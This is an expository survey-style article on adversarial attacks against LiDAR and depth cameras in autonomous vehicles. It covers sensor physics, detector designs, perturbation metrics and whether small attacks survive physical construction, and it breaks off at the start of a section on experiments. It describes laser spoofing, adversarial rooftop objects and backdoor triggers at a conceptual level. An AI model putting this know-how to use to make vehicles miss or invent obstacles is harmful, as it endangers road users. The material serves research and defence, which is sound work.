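# Imperceptibility and physical realisability in adversarial attacks on LiDAR and depth cameras

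## How LiDAR and depth cameras measure distance, and how they are attacked

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensors and depth cameras measure the distance to objects. Autonomous cars, drones and robots use these measurements to find objects and steer around them. Both kinds of sensor output a point cloud, a set of 3D positions, often with a reflected intensity for each. An adversarial attack on such a sensor deliberately changes the recorded points or the scene itself so that the software processing the points makes an error the attacker chose, such as missing a car.

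Two attacks lie near opposite ends of what researchers have tried. In one, an attacker shifts every point of a recorded point cloud by about a centimetre, each in a direction chosen to confuse the software. Someone comparing plots of the cloud before and after would struggle to tell them apart. In the other, an attacker fixes a strangely shaped object to the roof of a car and the software stops reporting the car, although anyone on the pavement can see the object. According to a common view, these attacks illustrate a trade-off in which changes small enough to escape notice are too fine to manufacture, so any shape that can be manufactured is easy to see.

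How far that holds depends first of all on how the sensors produce their points.

### Scanning LiDAR

A scanning LiDAR sends a short laser pulse in a known direction, waits for the reflection and times the round trip. The light covers the path twice, so the distance is

$$r = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the time between sending and receiving. The times are tiny. A car 30 m away returns the pulse after 200 nanoseconds, and one centimetre of distance corresponds to about 67 picoseconds.

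*Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) divides a LiDAR into a rangefinder, which does the timing, and a scanning system, which steers the beam with a rotating assembly or a tiny mirror on a chip. Flash LiDARs instead light the whole scene at once and collect the returns on an array, as a camera does. Most commercial models work at a wavelength of 905 nanometres (*PhantomLiDAR*, 2024), which is in the near-infrared and invisible to people.

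The sensor measures only distance. Its scanning mechanism fixes the direction of each ray, and the electronics record that direction along with the firing time. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that simulates attacks on LiDAR, models the LiDAR behind the public driving recordings of the robotaxi company Waymo as 64 vertically stacked beams, each firing at steps of 0.1358° around the horizon. That makes roughly 170,000 rays per turn, at ten turns a second. A point's position is its ray's direction multiplied by the measured distance, so a timing error can move the point only towards the sensor or away from it. A real scan also cannot contain points between the rays, which limits what a physical attack can produce.

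In the simple case, each ray yields one point, from the nearest surface that reflects enough light back to the sensor, and nothing behind that surface is recorded. A pulse that clips the edge of an object may hit two surfaces, and some sensors keep both returns. A ray yields no point if it goes into the sky or hits something that absorbs the pulse or reflects it away from the sensor. Software cannot tell from a single missing point which of these happened.

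How much light comes back depends on distance and surface. In the model that Li and Ibanez-Guzman use, the received power follows

$$P_r \propto \frac{E_p\,\beta}{r^2},$$

with $E_p$ the energy of the pulse and $\beta$ the reflectance of the surface, which varies with the material and with the angle at which the beam strikes. The same surface returns a hundredth as much light at 100 m as at 10 m, and eye-safety rules stop manufacturers from simply turning up the laser. The sensor reports the strength of each return as the point's intensity. A road sign and a tyre at the same distance can therefore look quite different in the data even before anyone considers their shapes.

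Repeated measurements of the same wall vary slightly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) attributes this range noise partly to uncertainty about exactly when the reflection arrives and to the way the target interacts with the beam. Sunlight and pulses from other LiDARs can also interfere. An attacker can interfere in the same way, because the receiver in the basic design accepts a pulse of the right wavelength that arrives at a plausible time, whatever its source. Spoofing means sending light to a sensor so that it records false distances or fails to record true ones.

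### Depth cameras

A depth camera produces an image in which each pixel stores a distance. Software can use the focal length to convert each pixel into a 3D point, so the result is again a point cloud, but it covers only the surfaces that face the camera. Robots mostly use stereo, structured-light and time-of-flight cameras.

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. The corner of a box appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and this shift, the disparity, shrinks as the box recedes:

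$$z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

Here $z$ is the depth, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $B$ the baseline (the distance between the lenses) and $d$ the disparity in pixels. Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues (2017), in *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras*, differentiate this formula to find how an error $\epsilon_d$ in the disparity turns into an error $\epsilon_z$ in the depth:

$$|\epsilon_z| = \frac{z^2}{fB}\,|\epsilon_d|.$$

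A stereo camera's matching error in pixels stays roughly constant, so its depth error grows with the square of the distance. Measurements on one R200 camera, whose lenses sit 70 mm apart, fit this well. The noise was 2.1 mm at 1 m, 8.0 mm at 2 m, and about 4 cm, or one per cent of the distance, at 4.1 m. A one-centimetre shift is therefore well above the noise at 1 m but well below it at 4.1 m.

All this assumes the software has matched the right features in the two images. On the R200, a disparity of one pixel corresponds to a distance of about 30 m. An object 10 m away has a disparity of three pixels, so a mismatch of one pixel would place it at 7.5 m or 15 m. Blank walls have no features to match, so the camera projects random infrared dots onto the scene.

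A structured-light camera replaces one of a stereo camera's two lenses with a projector, which casts a known infrared pattern. The depth of a surface determines how far the pattern appears to shift, so the stereo formula still applies, with the projector as the second viewpoint. To measure this shift, the first Microsoft Kinect compared small patches of its infrared image, typically 9 by 9 pixels, with a stored copy of the dot pattern and took the best match (Sarbolandi, Lefloch and Kolb, 2015, *Kinect Range Sensing*). According to Gammelli and colleagues, such cameras work well between about 0.5 and 4 m and struggle in bright light.

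Time-of-flight cameras share LiDAR's principle but usually do the timing differently. They flood the scene with infrared light whose brightness rises and falls at a frequency $f_m$, and each pixel measures how far the returning wave lags behind the outgoing one. A lag of $\phi$ radians gives

$$r = \frac{c\,\phi}{4\pi f_m}.$$

Because the wave repeats, objects at different distances can give the same reading. At 30 MHz, for instance, an object at 6 m produces the same lag as one at 1 m. The second Kinect extended the range of unambiguous readings by measuring at three frequencies. At the edge of an object, a pixel collects light from both the foreground and the background, so the measured distance may match neither.

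How an attacker can falsify a distance depends on how the sensor measures it. LiDAR and time-of-flight cameras measure distance from when light arrives, while stereo and structured-light cameras measure it by matching two patterns.

### From points to labelled boxes

A detector is a model that turns a point cloud or an image into labelled boxes around cars, people and other objects. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write it as a function from a point cloud to a set of 3D boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Each box has a centre, a length, width and height, and usually a heading.

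Points come in no fixed order and in varying numbers, which ordinary image networks cannot handle. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes the usual solutions. VoxelNet divides space into a regular grid of small cells, or voxels, summarises the points in each cell and runs a 3D network over the grid. PointPillars uses vertical columns instead of cells, which flattens the scene into something like a picture from above, so it can use a 2D network that needs less computation. PointNet works on the raw points. It computes a list of features for every point and keeps only the largest value of each feature across the whole cloud, so the order of the points does not matter.

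These designs have different weaknesses. Moving a point by even a millimetre changes the contents of two voxels if the point crosses from one into the other. In PointNet, a limited set of points supplies all the largest values, so an attacker who finds those points can ignore the rest.

The boxes then go to the parts of the vehicle that plan a path and operate the brakes and steering. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a systematisation of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, notes that each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception can lead to a sudden stop or a collision. Many vehicles also use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, such as cameras and LiDAR, into one estimate of the scene. For an attack to work, a false LiDAR reading may then have to be consistent with a camera image.

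### Attacks as optimisation problems

Sensor noise also moves points about, and detectors mostly cope with it. An adversarial attack does more damage with less movement because the attacker searches for the smallest or cheapest change that causes a chosen error. For an attack that moves points, Guesmi and Shafique write the search as the minimisation of

$$-\sum_i \mathrm{IoU}(p_i, p^*)\,\log(1 - s_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j \lVert \delta_j \rVert^2 .$$

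The first sum runs over the boxes $p_i$ that the detector places on the target, with confidence scores $s_i$. IoU (intersection over union) is the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit. The first sum is large when the detector places a confident box close to the true box $p^*$, so the attacker lowers it by reducing the overlap or the confidence. The second sum penalises the movement $\delta_j$ of every point, weighted by $\lambda$. Other measures of the distance between two point clouds can replace this second sum.

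Cheng and colleagues set up the search for a solid object in a similar way, but they vary the shape of a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. At each step, a program calculates where the LiDAR's rays would hit the mesh. They require the object to be physically feasible, but feasibility is hard to write as a formula, so they limit how far the shape can depart from its starting form and add a penalty for rough surfaces.

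The claimed trade-off arises because the two problems reward the same kind of detection failure but penalise different things. With a penalty on movement, an attack can still produce an arrangement of points that no solid surface would return to a LiDAR. A penalty on roughness favours smoother objects, but these can still look out of place on a car.

Editing recorded sensor data directly is a digital attack. A physical attack changes the world, or the light reaching the sensor, so that the sensor itself records false data. Research on physical attacks commonly assumes that the attacker has no access to the vehicle's computers. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) state this assumption explicitly in *SoK*, an earlier systematisation that also covers drones and guided vehicles in warehouses.

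Researchers disagree about which physical attacks are practical. *OBJVanish* (2025) describes both point perturbation and spoofing as hard to carry out, because perturbation relies on acquired sensor data and spoofing takes special equipment and expertise. Cheng and colleagues also doubt that spoofing works reliably outside controlled conditions, and regard objects as the greater threat. A year later, Zhang and colleagues call a roadside laser a practical threat. If they are right, an attacker can carry out a physical attack with light that people cannot see. The comparison of shifted points with rooftop objects leaves out this possibility.

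Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how slightly moving each point, or each corner of a mesh, would change the detector's output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe outputs. The attacker can still design the attack on a substitute model and rely on it to transfer, meaning that it also works against the target model. Cheng and colleagues calculate each step of the attack on the substitute but keep it only if it also worsens the target's detections. Spoofing can require less knowledge. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues simulate, a laser replays the points of a previously recorded car, and the attacker needs the LiDAR's publicly available scan pattern but no knowledge of the detector's internals.

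An attacker may want to hide an object, create a fake one or change where one appears to be. A vehicle may drive into a car that its detector has missed, or brake hard for one that does not exist. Guesmi and Shafique note that displacement can cause either outcome, because making a detected car appear closer may trigger emergency braking, while making it appear further away or in another lane may lead to a collision. Displacement has had less attention than the other two, and in 2022 Xu and colleagues listed altering an obstacle's position by LiDAR spoofing among the attacks that earlier work had not considered, and built a prototype on recorded driving data.

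The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack has its intended effect, but studies count it differently. Zhang and colleagues count an invented car as a success if the detector reports a box that overlaps the intended position with an IoU of at least 0.7, and they count a real car as hidden if no reported box reaches that overlap. A car can therefore count as hidden even if the detector still reports it. For a 4.5 m car, placing the box slightly more than 0.8 m too far forward is enough to bring the overlap below 0.7. Cheng and colleagues instead report the relative fall in average precision, a score that summarises a detector's accuracy over a whole dataset. A success rate of 50% then means that this score has halved, not necessarily that half the cars went undetected.

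## What it means for an attack to be imperceptible

The word "imperceptible" came to point clouds from research on photographs, where an attacker changes the pixels so slightly that a person notices nothing, but an image classifier gives the photograph the wrong label. The person looks at the same pixels that the classifier takes as input, so a single limit on the size of the change can cover both. This does not hold for LiDAR, because the detector's input is a list of positions that a person at the roadside, looking at the street itself, never sees. The point cloud stays inside the vehicle's computers unless an engineer later plots a recording of it.

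As a result, the literature uses "imperceptible" for three different properties. A change to a point cloud is small in the data if the altered cloud is close to the original by a stated distance measure, which a program can calculate from the two clouds without a human observer. An attack is invisible to the eye if it produces nothing that a person at the scene could see, for example because the light is infrared. It is inconspicuous if people at the scene can see it but find it too ordinary to be suspicious. They have no original to compare it with, so they judge it by what they expect to see there. A ladder would attract attention on a hearse but not on a builder's van, and the judgement also varies from person to person.

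Research on "imperceptible" point clouds mostly measures smallness in the data, even where the stated aim is to deceive the human eye.

### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose the original cloud $P$ has points $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and the attacker moves each $p_i$ to $p'_i$, which gives the altered cloud $P'$. The L2 norm adds up the squared lengths of all the moves and takes the root:

$$D_{L_2} = \sqrt{\sum_i \lVert p'_i - p_i \rVert^2}.$$

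This requires a pairing between old and new points, so it cannot handle an attack that adds or deletes some. The Chamfer distance needs no pairing. It averages the squared distance from each point to the nearest point of the other cloud, in both directions:

$$D_C = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{p' \in P'} \min_{p \in P} \lVert p' - p \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \min_{p' \in P'} \lVert p - p' \rVert^2.$$

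The Hausdorff distance replaces the average with the worst case:

$$D_H = \max_{p' \in P'} \min_{p \in P} \lVert p' - p \rVert^2.$$

*Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2019) uses these versions. Some other papers keep only the first half of the Chamfer distance, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

The measures can give very different results for the same attack. In a cloud of 1,000 points at least 25 cm apart, a point moved by 10 cm or less is still closer to its own original position than to any other original point. One attacker moves every point by 1 cm, and another moves a single point by 10 cm. The table leaves out the squares in the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances to keep the results in ordinary lengths, and it gives both distances only from the altered cloud to the original.

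| Change | L2 norm | Mean distance to nearest original point | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 points move 1 cm | 0.32 m | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| One point moves 10 cm | 0.10 m | 0.01 cm | 10 cm |

By the L2 norm, moving all 1,000 points of a cloud by 1 cm is about three times as large a change as moving one point by 10 cm. By the mean distance it is a hundred times as large (ten times if the distances are squared), and by the Hausdorff distance it is a tenth as large. In a plot of the cloud, a viewer notices the single moved point because it sticks out from an otherwise clean surface, while a 1 cm shift is hard to see among points 25 cm apart. The L2 norm also grows with the number of points, so the same 1 cm shift applied to 100,000 points gives 3.2 m.

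In this example the direction of the moves makes no difference to any of the three measures. Wen and colleagues therefore add a fourth, which compares how curved the surface is around each point before and after the attack. For a point $p$ with $k$ nearest neighbours $q$, and with $n_p$ the direction perpendicular to the surface there, they estimate the curvature as

$$\kappa(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q} \left| \left\langle \frac{q-p}{\lVert q-p \rVert},\, n_p \right\rangle \right|.$$

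On a flat surface every neighbour lies sideways from $p$, so $\kappa$ is zero. It rises as neighbours lie further above or below. Local curvature consistency is then the average squared change,

$$D_\kappa = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{p' \in P'} \bigl(\kappa'(p') - \kappa(p)\bigr)^2,$$

where $p$ is the original point closest to $p'$ and $\kappa'$ is the curvature estimate for the altered cloud.

If the 1,000 points form a flat wall, in a grid with 25 cm gaps, moving them all outwards by 1 cm gives a $D_\kappa$ of zero, as it should, because the wall keeps its shape. Moving alternate points 1 cm out and 1 cm in gives about 0.006 with four neighbours per point. Moving the single point 10 cm out gives about 0.0002, because $D_\kappa$ is also an average and a lone outlier barely affects it.

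### From small shifts to plausible shapes

The first attacks on point clouds took their limits on perturbations from image research. According to *PWAVEP* (2026), a defence against such attacks, these early attacks often left conspicuous points detached from the object's surface. Much of the later work tries to get rid of those points.

In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) attacked a PointNet classifier, which gives one label to an isolated object and draws no bounding boxes. Their objects came from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed shapes. They sampled 1,024 points evenly from the surface of each object and scaled each cloud to fit a ball of radius one. Most later studies use a similar set-up. These clouds include an object's back and underside, which a LiDAR in one place never records, so the results are weak evidence of how an attack would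 fare on a real scan.

Xiang and colleagues moved points to make PointNet output a chosen wrong label, and succeeded in all 2,250 combinations of object and target label. The changes had an average L2 norm of 0.30. If that were spread evenly, each point would move by about one per cent of the radius of the unit ball that each object is scaled to fit, or a little over 2 cm on an object the size of a car. They based their judgement that the change was "nearly indistinguishable" on pictures of an altered bottle.

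The movement was uneven, though. Wen and colleagues repeated the attack and then applied a filter that removes points unusually far from their neighbours. Removing one per cent of the points, about ten per object, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1.42%. A more aggressive version reached only 3.21%, so the attack had apparently depended mostly on a few outliers. The filter works without a copy of the original cloud, so an attacker has a reason to avoid outliers even if no person will ever see them.

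Xiang and colleagues also tried adding points. Their attack added 51 points on average when they limited the Chamfer distance and 88 when they limited the Hausdorff distance, but the outliers were more obvious with the Chamfer limit. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) defines the smallest attack as the one that changes the fewest points. In its opening example, the attack changes 15 of 1,024 points.

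In one of the 2018 attacks, Xiang and colleagues aimed for something closer to inconspicuousness. They placed up to three miniature aeroplanes around an object, reasoning that people might take them for harmless things that happened to be nearby. They had small hovering drones in mind. Three aeroplanes produced the chosen wrong label in 97.3% of cases, and a single one in 54.6%. Their formula keeps each aeroplane close to the object and to its own original shape, but it doesn't measure suspicion, so people would have to judge whether three aircraft around a bottle look ordinary.

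Wen and colleagues suggested that limits from image research work poorly in 3D because of how people see point clouds. The patterns in a photograph hide faint noise, but a plotted point cloud has no texture or shading. Viewers rely on depth and outline instead, and a few stray points make the outline look spiky. Their attack, GeoA³, minimises a weighted sum of the Chamfer distance, the Hausdorff distance and curvature consistency. It still succeeded 83.47% of the time after the filter removed one per cent of the points. This fell to 24.51% without the Hausdorff term and 53.85% without the curvature term, while dropping the Chamfer term made almost no difference.

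Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, replaced the penalty with a rule: a point may slide along the surface but not leave it. If $g$ is the direction in which moving a point most affects the classifier's output, the attack uses only the part of $g$ that lies in the plane touching the surface at that point,

$$g_t = g - \langle g, n_p \rangle\, n_p.$$

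The attack takes a small step, re-estimates the surface direction and repeats. Against PointNet with an outlier filter, it caused a wrong label in 97.4% of cases, compared with 69.6% for GeoA³ and 12.0% for the 2018 attack.

The rule works less well at edges and corners, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A point that slides a distance $t$ along the tangent plane of a surface with radius of curvature $R$ ends up $\sqrt{R^2+t^2}-R$ off the surface. A 1 cm slide leaves the point 0.05 mm off a gentle curve with a radius of 1 m, but 4 mm off a rounded edge with a radius of 1 cm. The surface direction is also harder to estimate at an edge.

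Huang and colleagues describe the strength of an attack and its invisibility as conflicting, because a tighter limit on the movement of points leaves fewer ways to fool the classifier. This conflict exists even for purely digital attacks, so it is different from the trade-off between imperceptibility and physical realisability.

By 2024 researchers had several definitions of imperceptibility to choose from, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Eidos*, tested what happens when an attack minimises only one of them. They attacked PointNet with 1,000 clouds. The attack first looks for any change that produces a wrong label, then reduces the chosen measure while trying to keep the label wrong. It succeeded every time, with these average distances:

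| Measure minimised | L2 norm | Chamfer (×10⁻⁴) | Hausdorff (×10⁻²) | Curvature consistency (×10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.071 | 0.61 | 1.41 | 0.12 |
| Chamfer | 0.507 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Hausdorff | 0.576 | 1.58 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Curvature consistency | 0.726 | 3.47 | 5.07 | 0.20 |

Minimising the Hausdorff distance gave the worst curvature consistency score, and vice versa. Oddly, minimising the L2 norm gave a better curvature consistency score than minimising curvature consistency itself. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues argue that single measures often fail to match what people notice and that attacks should combine several. Their results show that the measures conflict, but cannot show which combination, if any, matches what people notice.

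In *Hide in Thicket*, Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024) argue that a changed shape can go unnoticed if it remains reasonable for the object. They think earlier attacks, which tried to preserve the original shape, started from a "misconception about imperceptibility". People spot a bump on a smooth surface because they know what the surface should look like, but they have no exact idea of how an intricate surface should look. Their attack, HiT-ADV, therefore adds smooth bumps in places that matter to the classifier and where the curvature varies a lot. These include the edges and corners where the sliding rule works worst.

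The argument doesn't assume that the viewer can compare the result with the original, so it is closer to asking whether a change is inconspicuous than whether it is small in the data. Lou and colleagues call the underlying claim about human vision an intuition, and they support it with pictures and geometric measures. HiT-ADV does best on a measure of how much the variation in curvature changes, scoring 0.47 against PointNet, compared with 0.95 for the next best attack (lower is better). But the attack uses that same variation to choose its locations, so its good score is partly a result of its design. Several older attacks do better on a measure of the spacing between neighbouring points.

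*Imperceptible 3D Point Cloud Attacks on Lattice-based Barycentric Coordinates* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2025) returns to preserving the surface. It divides the space around an object into small tetrahedra, describes each point by its position relative to the four corners of its tetrahedron, and penalises changes in these relative positions. Adding the penalty to a simple attack on PointNet cut the average L2 norm from 0.79 to 0.25 and the Hausdorff distance from 0.056 to 0.004, while the success rate stayed at 100%.

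Their comparison of older attacks shows the same disagreement between measures as the example with 1,000 points. The sliding attack of Huang and colleagues makes just over half as much change as GeoA³ by the L2 norm (0.73 against 1.31), but about five times as much by the Hausdorff distance. Which attack counts as less perceptible therefore depends on the measure.

*Topo-ADV* (2026) reports a 100% success rate on noisy real-world point clouds and describes the distortion as low. The Chamfer distance was 0.0037 for PointNet and 0.0396 for DGCNN, a classifier that links each point to its neighbours. The second figure is more than ten times the first, and without a threshold from tests with viewers, it is hard to know whether both count as low.

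### Studies with human viewers

Wen and colleagues showed 128 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk snapshots of an original point cloud and two altered versions, one from GeoA³ and one from the 2018 attack, and asked which altered version looked more like the original. The workers chose the GeoA³ version in 82.06% of 1,500 trials.

That is good evidence that GeoA³'s point clouds look closer to the originals than the older attack's do. It does not show whether people would notice either attack, since a participant can find both versions obviously wrong and still prefer one. To test detection, researchers would show participants one cloud at a time, altered in some trials and untouched in others, and ask which it was. If participants answered "altered" equally often in both kinds of trial, they could not perceive the change.

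*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) comes somewhat closer to this. It concerns backdoors, where an attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that the model later responds to a hidden trigger. Twenty participants with a background in computer science viewed ten groups of pictures, each showing a clean cloud and five altered versions, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that someone had modified the altered ones. This is the right question, but the participants could see the clean cloud and knew what to look for. As the paper describes it, the study also did not include an untouched cloud among those to be rated, so it could not measure how often people suspect a cloud that nobody has changed.

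Both studies also used pictures of point clouds, so their results apply much more to an engineer checking a recording than to a pedestrian looking at the object. If Wen and colleagues are right that people notice outliers because plotted points lack texture and shading, people may judge a real object, which has both, quite differently. For example, a shadow can reveal a shallow dent, or a busy fabric pattern can hide it.

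### An infrared beam, a sofa and a dent

Suppose an attacker aims an infrared laser at a LiDAR and makes it report a car that is not there. The false car may consist of hundreds of points, so the change to the data is not small. The L2 norm of the change is not defined, because the new points have no counterparts in the original. People cannot see the beam, but they can see the laser, which somebody has to place where its light can reach the sensor. A box on a tripod might pass as surveying equipment beside roadworks but look strange outside a school.

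Suppose the attacker straps a 2 m sofa to the roof of a car. The LiDAR on Waymo's vehicles sends out rays in steps of 0.1358°, which puts neighbouring rays about 4.7 cm apart at 20 m, so each beam that sweeps across the sofa hits it with about 42 rays. This change to the point cloud is large and plainly visible, but it may still be inconspicuous, since people do move furniture this way. Most drivers would think little of it on a Saturday afternoon in town, but they would find it stranger if the same car and sofa passed them every day for a week.

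A 3 cm dent in that sofa is harder to classify, because the size of the change depends on what counts as the original. Say the LiDAR records 400 points on the sofa and the dent moves 40 of them back by 3 cm. Compared with the undented sofa, the L2 norm is 19 cm, the mean distance to the nearest original point is 0.3 cm and the Hausdorff distance is 3 cm. Compared with the unloaded car, the dented sofa is as large a change as the undented one. Cheng and colleagues' limit on how far a mesh may depart from its starting form makes the first comparison, so it can keep an object close to an ordinary sofa but cannot make adding the sofa a small change to the data.

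The sensor matters as well. With the R200 depth camera, a 3 cm dent stands out from the noise at 1 m but not at 4.1 m. A person can see the dent in a sofa from close by, but cushions sag and few people know exactly where a particular sofa's surface should be. Lou and colleagues expect changes to go unnoticed on this kind of surface. People would notice the same dent in a car's bonnet at once, although most would probably assume it was parking damage.

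## What physical realisability requires, and why small changes often fail it

A 3 cm dent in a sofa can affect a detector only if some of the LiDAR's rays land in it and the sensor measures their distances finely enough for the dent to show. An attacker who edits a recording avoids both limits, because a program can put any point anywhere. An attacker who changes the physical scene is restricted to the point clouds that a real scene can produce.

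### The realisable set

Let $w$ describe a scene completely, including its objects, materials and lights, and let $S_\theta(w)$ be the point cloud that a sensor at position and orientation $\theta$ returns for it. If $\mathcal{W}$ is the collection of scenes that the attacker could build, the realisable set is

$$\mathcal{R}_\theta = \{\, S_\theta(w) : w \in \mathcal{W} \,\}.$$

A digital attack can use any point cloud close to the original, but a physical attack can use only clouds that the sensor could record from a scene the attacker can build. Noise makes the cloud slightly different on every scan, so a useful attack has to work for most of the clouds that a scene produces. The possible scenes also depend on the attacker's means, since bolting objects to a car's roof allows scenes that tape alone does not.

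The rays have fixed directions, so changing the scene can change only the distance measured along each ray, which rules out most edits. A digital attacker who moves $n$ points chooses $3n$ numbers, but a physical attacker can control at most $n$. If an attack moves a point 1 cm in a random direction, the part of the move along the ray has a root-mean-square length of about 0.58 cm, and no change to the scene can produce the sideways part. Adding points is difficult too. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) points out that LiDARs on autonomous vehicles keep only the strongest return, so each ray gives at most one point.

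Because of occlusion, an attacker can't change points independently of one another. A board 50 cm wide at a distance of 10 m hides a strip 1 m wide at 20 m, so adding points in front of a car also removes points from the car or from whatever stands behind it. Solid objects also have closed, or watertight, surfaces, which makes isolated points similarly difficult to produce. A digital attack can place a point 10 cm from a car door with nothing around it, but a physical attack needs an object there and something to hold it up, and the support may block other rays.

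The attacker then has to make the shape and put it in the right place. Turning a 1 m wide object by one degree moves its ends by almost 1 cm, and some digital attacks move no point further than that. Precision at this size is also expensive. In *AE-Morpher*, a study of why adversarial objects lose their effect in the physical world, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that a printer able to make an object of roughly 60 by 58 by 38 cm was priced at $29,999.

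An object's material also affects detection. Returning light weakens with the square of the distance, so a surface that reflects a tenth as much light as another drops out of the scan at about a third of the distance. Many detectors take each point's intensity as an input, so they can give different results for two objects of the same shape in different paint.

Finally, one object has to work from every position at which it matters. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a LiDAR that turns ten times a second moves 1.4 m between scans. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes shapes optimised for nine viewing angles at once, or for nine positions. In general the attacker wants a scene $w$ that maximises the average success over all the poses the vehicle will pass through,

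$$\max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[\text{success}\bigl(S_\theta(w)\bigr)\bigr],$$

whereas an attack on a single recorded scan has to succeed for only one $\theta$.

### The same problem in malware

People who write malicious software face a version of this problem, because a program that evades a classifier still has to run. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish between the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, and the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a classifier takes as input. A function $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features $x$. An attacker can calculate a change $\delta^*$ to the features that would produce the wrong label, but then needs a real object with those features, and $\varphi$ usually has no inverse. Making the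 object work requires further changes, so the attacker ends up with an object $z'$ for which

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta^* + \eta.$$

Pierazzi and colleagues call $\eta$ the side-effect features.

For a LiDAR, $\varphi$ is the scan. Suppose $\delta^*$ moves five points on a car door outwards. An object that does this will probably also move some neighbouring points and hide others, and $\eta$ includes all of these side effects. Optics and the object's shape determine them, rather than the attacker's calculation, so they can help the attack or spoil it.

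Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with real objects can exist only if some change to the features fools the classifier while respecting the constraints. They also prove that such an attack must exist if, in addition, the attacker can produce every permitted change by altering the object. Digital photographs meet this second condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Digital attacks on point clouds treat points the same way, but someone building a physical scene can't set points independently. If an attack also ignores the rays, its changes break the constraints, so it doesn't establish even the first condition.

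Side effects particularly threaten attacks that aim to be small, because such an attack typically stops soon after the classifier's output changes and so leaves little margin. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the side effects $\eta$ may then help or hurt the attack, and the attacker cannot know which in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues sort the constraints on real objects into four kinds. For a load on a car's roof, these would cover what the attacker can attach, whether the car can still drive, whether the load looks plausible to people, and whether its effect survives ordinary processing such as an outlier filter. None of the four requires the change in the data to be small, and they consider a limit on the size of the change to the features less relevant for real objects. Plausibility is close to inconspicuousness, and they note that checking it often takes human judges.

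Constraints of this sort do not necessarily make attacks difficult. In experiments with about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced working malicious apps that evaded a classifier, taking a few minutes for each. They did this by adding pieces of harmless apps. But the extra bulk of an object is in plain view, unlike the extra code in an app, which the phone's owner never sees.

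### The argument that small changes are lost

The usual case for a trade-off between imperceptibility and realisability runs as follows:

1. An attack that is small in the data depends on moving particular points by particular amounts.
2. Neither sensors nor manufacturing can control individual points that precisely.
3. The attack therefore loses its effect once somebody builds the object and a sensor scans it.
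4. Larger changes survive this process.

It would follow that an attacker who wants a working object must make a large change. Concluding that people will notice the object also requires assuming that large changes attract attention. That assumption is questionable, because people may pay little attention to a sofa on a car roof.

Digital attacks give some evidence that adversarial changes depend on particular points. Removing one per cent of the points defeated almost every instance of the 2018 attack by Xiang and colleagues. The claim about sensors rests largely on geometry.

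Two neighbouring rays separated by an angle $\alpha$ are about $r\tan\alpha$ apart at distance $r$. Zhu and colleagues give a range of 0.17° to 2° for the vertical separation on vehicle LiDARs and 0.1° to 0.4° for the horizontal one. With 0.4° vertically and 0.2° horizontally, an upright square board measuring 1 m on each side meets the following numbers of rays:

| Distance | Vertical gap | Horizontal gap | Scan lines on the board | Points on the board |
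|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 7 cm | 3.5 cm | 14 | 410 |
| 30 m | 21 cm | 10.5 cm | 5 | 46 |
| 60 m | 42 cm | 21 cm | 2 | 11 |

Sensors differ in how densely they sample an object. Guesmi and Shafique's table of models lists the Velodyne VLP-16 with 16 beams across 30° and the VLS-128 with 128 beams across 40°. If the beams were evenly spaced, the VLP-16's would be just over a metre apart at 30 m and could all miss the board, while about six of the VLS-128's would hit it.

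Suppose the attack depends on a spike 2 cm across. With the spacing in the table, and treating each beam as a thin line, a ray hits the tip in about one scan in six at 10 m and one in 55 at 30 m. The attacker cannot improve the odds by placing the spike in the path of a ray, because the rays move. If a bump in the road tilts the sensor by 0.1°, the scan lines shift by 5 cm at 30 m. Even on a flat road, a beam that points 2° downwards lands almost 5 cm higher on the board after the car moves 1.4 m closer.

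Range noise can also hide a small change in shape. The noise varies between sensors, but a standard deviation of 2 cm serves as an illustration. If one ray lands in a 1 cm dent facing the sensor and another lands beside it, the sensor measures the dented point as farther away only 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no dent. A dent is slightly easier to detect on a slanted surface, because a 1 cm dent lengthens the path by 2 cm when the beam arrives at 60° to the perpendicular.

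### What happens when attacks leave the recording

Experiments on this question differ in how much of the physical process they include.

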